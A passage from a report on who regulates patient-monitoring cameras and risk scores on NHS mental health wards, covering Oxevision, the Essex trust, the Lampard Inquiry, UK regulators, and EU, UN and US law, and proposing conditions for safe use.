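Many organisations can intervene after a ward tool is bought and before it causes harm, but each controls only part of the process. *Patient safety regulation in the NHS*, an older mapping study, counted more than 126 organisations with some regulatory influence on NHS providers, in addition to the 211 local bodies that bought care at the time. Stop Oxevision complains that regulators passed responsibility to one another or took no position. It says NHS England had first heard concerns about Oxevision cameras by April 2021.

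| Who | When they can act | Main power | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device regulator | Before and during sale | Stop a company selling a device | Run the ward that uses it |
| NHS trust, as buyer and through its board | Any time | Refuse, pause or remove the tool | Judge its own decision independently |
| CQC | During use | Restrict or prosecute the trust | Regulate the device |
| Data regulator | During use | Order an organisation to stop using data | Decide whether the care is good |
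| Ombudsman | After a complaint | Recommend payment and changes | Force a trust to comply |
| Tribunal | During detention | End the detention | Order a camera off |
| Coroner | After a death | Demand a written reply to concerns | Order a change |
| Public inquiry | When ministers set one up | Compel evidence and make recommendations | Enforce them |

### Before a tool reaches patients

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. A camera that measures pulse and breathing to monitor a patient's health is a medical device, but other functions of the same product may not be. Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a company might avoid regulation by selling a violence score as a management tool. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients may also avoid regulation, because UK device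 law mainly covers products that companies put on the market.

When Elise Sebastian died, the system had raised an alarm, but staff had turned the volume off. The maker could therefore argue that the device worked. The MHRA, which regulates medical devices, could still ask why the design let staff silence the alarm. There seems to be no published MHRA action over this.

Device regulation is changing. A national commission on AI in healthcare took evidence between December 2025 and February 2026. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 responses disagreed that the current rules are sufficient. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure is not a reliable measure of wider opinion. The commission then recommended giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers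 and telling patients when AI is used in their care, according to the government announcement *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. The government plans to rely less on one-off approval and to monitor devices throughout their use. Continued monitoring would suit ward software, whose accuracy can fall when patients or staff habits change, but it would still miss tools that are not legally devices.

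The trust that buys a tool has the most direct control over it. Leicestershire piloted Oxevision and decided against it, and North East London removed it from most of its wards. But a trust that has paid for cameras and told families they keep patients safe has reasons not to find fault with them.

After the ombudsman's decision on Miss B, the Essex trust's board held an extraordinary meeting about Oxevision, according to minutes cited by Stop Oxevision. Zephan Trent, the executive who had explained the system to the Lampard Inquiry, confirmed in its *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025) that he was not clinically qualified; his professional qualification was in investment analysis. Executives don't all need to be clinicians, but a board in this position needs clinical advice that is independent of the company, especially when the company took part in most of the research.

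### NHS England's eight principles

NHS England's letter to trusts in September 2023 urged them to make sure their use of the technology was lawful and listed possible legal problems, NSUN reports. Detailed national guidance followed on 7 February 2025. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* asks trusts to do the following:

1. Respect human rights, and record how staff balanced one right against another.
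2. Decide for each patient, seek consent from everyone who has capacity, and never apply a technology to a whole ward.
3. Give patients fair access, and assess the effect on equality before buying.
4. Involve people who have been inpatients in buying, testing and evaluating the technology.
5. Protect patients' time with staff, and never use technology to make up for low staffing.
6. Write safety plans with the patient, and use technology only where it is proportionate to the risk.
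7. Examine the evidence before buying.
8. Measure the effects on patients regularly, including by characteristics such as ethnicity and sex, and consider people with past trauma or paranoia.

Each patient's care plan should name the technology, give the reason for using it, set a date for review and explain how to withdraw consent. The patient should get a copy. A trust has to repeat its assessments before using the technology on another kind of ward. This would have applied to North East London, which began with seclusion rooms and then put cameras in ordinary bedrooms. Every trust also needs a contingency plan in case it has to withdraw the technology.

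The evidence principle lets a trust buy a product "with caution" even if it finds only minimal good evidence, provided it runs a trial and an independent evaluation before a full rollout. NHS England allows this although the systematic review it requested found no good evidence of improved safety, a finding it quotes in the introduction. Many trusts had completed their rollouts years earlier. For them, the equivalent would be to evaluate the system now and be willing to remove it.

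Risk scores may fall partly outside the guidance, which covers monitoring and patient safety tools but excludes electronic patient records and other core information systems. A trust could argue that the exclusion applies to a score built into its records system, although NHS England asks trusts to follow the principles wherever they are relevant.

### What inspectors check

The CQC published a guide for its own staff in August 2025. According to the CQC's *Brief guide* (2025), inspectors should look for:

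- an individual care plan or risk assessment covering the technology;
- staff who have had training and understand its proper use;
- policies on privacy, dignity and access to data;
- evidence that patients still get the in-person care they need, and that the aim is not to cut staff;
- clear signs, including the name of the person in charge of the surveillance.

The CQC regards these systems as therapeutic tools that hospitals should use as CCTV only in exceptional circumstances, such as when checking an allegation that staff abused a patient.

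The CQC's guide is weaker on consent than NHS England's principles. For detained patients, it expects hospitals to follow the Mental Health Act's code of practice and consider the patient's views. It mentions consent and best-interests assessments only for "other cases". NHS England wants staff to seek consent from every patient with capacity, detained or not. A hospital could therefore listen to a detained patient's refusal, record its reasons and turn the camera on anyway, and an inspector might accept that. But an inspector could also criticise the hospital, because the CQC lists NHS England's principles among its good practice resources. The two organisations could easily remove this ambiguity.

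The CQC can issue warning notices, put conditions on a hospital's registration and prosecute. Breaching the regulation on consent is an offence, so the CQC can prosecute even if no one has been injured. Its inspectors can also use the regulations on dignity, safe care, staffing and governance. It is unclear what came of NHS England's referral of ten trusts to the CQC, and there seems to be no published prosecution over bedroom cameras.

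Prosecution can also come very late. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the Essex trust over hazards that one of its predecessors had left on wards where 11 patients died between 2004 and 2015. A court fined the trust £1.5 million in 2021.

### Whether the principles bind anyone

When NHS England published the principles, NSUN immediately objected that trusts have no obligation to follow them and face no consequences if they don't. It also argued that patients should not have to sue to make their care legal. NSUN wants NHS England to halt the use of all for-profit surveillance technologies and write enforceable safeguards with patients. It complained that NHS England had not explained who helped to write the principles, or whether any of those people had been patients. The document credits a conference and a project on vision-based monitoring, but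 these credits do not show how much influence patients had.

The law already requires much of what is in the guidance. A trust that ignores consent or privacy may breach the Human Rights Act, data protection law or the CQC's regulations, whatever the status of the guidance. The principles also give patients, lawyers and inspectors a published standard to quote.

This reply works well for consent and privacy but much less well for evidence. No general law requires a trust to run an independent evaluation of a camera system before installing it on every ward, to involve former patients, or to publish results by ethnic group. If a trust skips these steps, an inspector would have to argue that this is poor governance.

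Events in Essex support NSUN's position. The trust there switched to an opt-in rule only after the ombudsman's decision in March 2026, 13 months after the principles appeared. North East London moved faster, and within five months its review had recommended removing the cameras from bedrooms. Both trusts had the same guidance, so the guidance alone evidently did not decide the outcome.

NHS England could make the principles binding by writing them into its contracts with trusts. However, the government plans to abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department, so ministers may have to decide whether to do this.

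### The data regulator

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can order an organisation to stop processing personal data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This may be the quickest legal way to stop unlawful filming across many trusts, because the ICO could act against a practice without waiting for each patient to complain.

In February 2024 the UK Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record staff attendance. It did so partly because employees had little real choice, given their employer's power over them. Patients on a locked ward have less choice than those employees did. But hospitals can rely on legal grounds that a leisure company cannot, such as the provision of health care, so the case does not settle whether the regulator would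 stop similar monitoring on a ward.

Bindmans, the law firm representing Stop Oxevision, has asked the ICO to investigate whether the system collects, processes and keeps patient data lawfully. Williamson reported in June 2026 that an investigation was under way, but Hits Radio mentioned only the request in October. The ICO does not appear to have published findings by early December 2026.

### Complaints, tribunals and inquests

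A patient normally has to complain to the trust before going to the ombudsman, whose recommendations are not legally binding, though trusts usually accept them. Miss B's complaint led to compensation, and the ombudsman also required the trust to revise its Oxevision rules. But she became an inpatient in 2021 and the decision came in 2026, and a complaint that takes years cannot help a patient who is frightened of the camera now.

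A tribunal works within weeks but decides only whether detention should continue. It can discount a weak risk score, but it cannot order the hospital to delete the score or switch off a camera. A patient would have to go to court for that. A claim under the Human Rights Act normally has to start within a year, which is a short time for someone recovering from a serious illness.

Coroners investigate deaths but not near misses, even when the cause is the same. If a coroner finds a continuing danger, they must report it to whoever can act on it. The recipient has 56 days to reply but doesn't have to change anything. Inquests in Essex have still revealed that staff had muted or reset alarms.

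### The Lampard Inquiry

The Lampard Inquiry into the Essex deaths can compel organisations to hand over documents. By 22 January 2026 it had sent 583 requests for information, including five formal notices requiring disclosure, according to its *Chair’s response to submissions made on 8 December 2025*. Some material still arrived late, and Baroness Lampard had recently served a notice on the Essex trust.

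The inquiry's terms of reference require recommendations, and Ireton explains in a briefing for the inquiry that the Inquiries Act 2005 then obliges the chair to include them in the report. The Act bars the chair from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability, and nobody has a legal duty to carry out the recommendations.

Hodge Jones & Allen, which represents many bereaved families, supported the December 2025 request to end bedroom use in Essex within three months, and proposed a narrower recommendation about the urgent need for consent. Lampard replied on 26 January 2026 without accepting or rejecting either. She wrote that she had to balance urgency against the need for "a firm evidential basis" and would decide after hearing more evidence on observations and technology, which was then planned for July. She also cancelled a hearing in April and added two more in 2027, with closing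 hearings that June. Without an interim recommendation, a decision on the three-month request would take at least 18 months.

The statisticians' verdict of "limited and cautious support" came at the July hearings. More evidence on the cameras followed in October, in what NSUN described as the last hearings on this subject before Lampard considered interim recommendations. According to Patient Safety Learning, Lampard said before the October hearings that resuscitation and monitoring technology were "not specific to Essex", so the evidence could matter to every mental health unit in the country.

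At the hearing on 20 October, Peter Mant asked for national suspension, and Brenda Campbell, representing other families, wanted an end to the cameras in inpatient bedrooms and wards. The inquiry also heard that five patients monitored by Oxevision at the Essex trust had died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years, EconoTimes reported. Judging whether the cameras made deaths more or less likely would also require the number of patients monitored and the deaths among similar patients who were not monitored.

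The Lampard Inquiry seems to have published no interim recommendation by early December 2026. The latest news on its *Updates* page was still the 2027 hearings, although the page changes rarely.

There is a reasonable case for the delay. Staff on some wards may have come to rely on the system at night, and switching it off suddenly could leave patients unchecked. Campaigners recognised this when they asked the trust to halt it "safely". But hospitals did not need firm evidence to install the cameras, so it seems odd to require it before removing them. The narrower proposal, that no hospital should film a patient who has capacity and has refused, avoids much of this difficulty because it does not depend on whether the cameras reduce self-harm.

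### European, UN and American law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has the most detailed rules on tools of this kind, though it does not apply to English wards. It classes medical AI as "high-risk" if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This would cover most software that measures vital signs or informs treatment. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. Hospitals must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

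The Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime purely from profiling or personality traits. An assault on a ward can be a crime, but the ban probably does not cover a hospital that uses recorded behaviour to plan care. The Act also bans software that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. On a ward, this mainly protects nurses. Software that infers patients' emotions or intentions from biometric data is instead classed as high-risk, and hospitals must tell people when they use it. A wristband that predicts aggression from heart rate would probably be high-risk on this basis, but a camera that only reports a pulse would not.

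The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duty to tell people about emotion recognition since August 2026. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and in August 2027 for medical devices, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions within the listed uses. A patient whose risk score came from a certified medical device could not rely on that right.

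The committee that oversees the UN disability convention goes further and rejects all detention on the ground of mental illness. The UK ratified the convention in 2009 and lets people complain to the committee once they have exhausted the UK courts. But the committee cannot order a release, and English tribunals apply the Mental Health Act even where the committee thinks the Act breaches the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention. In both countries, the convention is mainly useful for arguing that the law should change.

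American federal rules are stricter about restraint than about cameras. Hospitals that take Medicare, the public insurance for older people, must respect patients' privacy and provide care in a safe setting. If staff restrain and seclude a patient at the same time, they must watch that patient continually, either face to face or from nearby with both video and audio. Hospitals must also report a death in restraint or seclusion to the federal government by the end of the next business day, but this requirement doesn't cover a death under video monitoring alone.

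Another federal rule, in force since May 2025, requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find tools that support decisions about care and use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule covers models that hospitals build themselves, which UK device law may miss. But the duty to search depends on those inputs, so it could miss a model that uses postcode and police contact instead.

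State laws differ widely. A 2025 Illinois law bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law does not cover physicians, so on the same ward it could restrict a psychologist but not a psychiatrist.

### Conditions for safe use

The guidance, the complaints and the failures in Essex support a fairly specific set of conditions, most of which apply to risk scores as well as cameras.

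| Condition | On the ward | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reason | Staff record why this patient needs the tool and when they will review it | CQC, by checking care plans |
| Off by default | A camera stays off until the patient consents or staff complete a best-interests decision | CQC, under its consent regulation |
| Logged alerts | The log shows when an alert sounded, when someone arrived and what they found | MHRA for the design, the trust for its use |
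| Published error rates by group | Patients can see how often the tool is wrong for people like them | NHS England or the health department |
| Independent evaluation | Researchers with no tie to the company compare wards with and without the tool | NHS England or the health department, through contracts |
| Right to challenge | Patients can see a score, correct the data and ask for a decision without it | ICO for the data, tribunals for detention |
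| Rule for switching off | The trust decides in advance what result would end its use | The trust's board, with the CQC checking |

A single hospital cannot meet the condition on error rates. Suppose a model flags about 60% of the patients who become violent. To estimate that figure for Black patients to within 10 percentage points either way, researchers would need about 92 Black patients who became violent. If 10% of Black patients become violent, the study would need about 920 Black patients, compared with the 73 in the Canadian test of PRIME. Hospitals using the same model would have to pool their results, which they are unlikely to do unless a national body requires it.

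A seclusion room may need an exception to the rule that cameras stay off, but only until staff can ask the patient. The exception should also require a written reason, because North East London's experience suggests that allowing cameras in seclusion can lead to their use everywhere.

The switch-off rule needs a numerical threshold, or a trust can always dismiss the latest problem as a one-off. For example, each month a manager could pick 100 alerts at random from a ward's log and count how many brought someone to the patient within two minutes. If the count fell below 90, the trust would turn off the alerts and put more staff on in-person checks until it had fixed the problem. A ward that responded to 95% of alerts in time would fail this test by chance only about one month in 90, while a ward that responded to 80% would fail it more than 99% of the time. The trust would have to keep enough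 staff on each shift to do those checks, so it could never safely use the cameras to cut staff.
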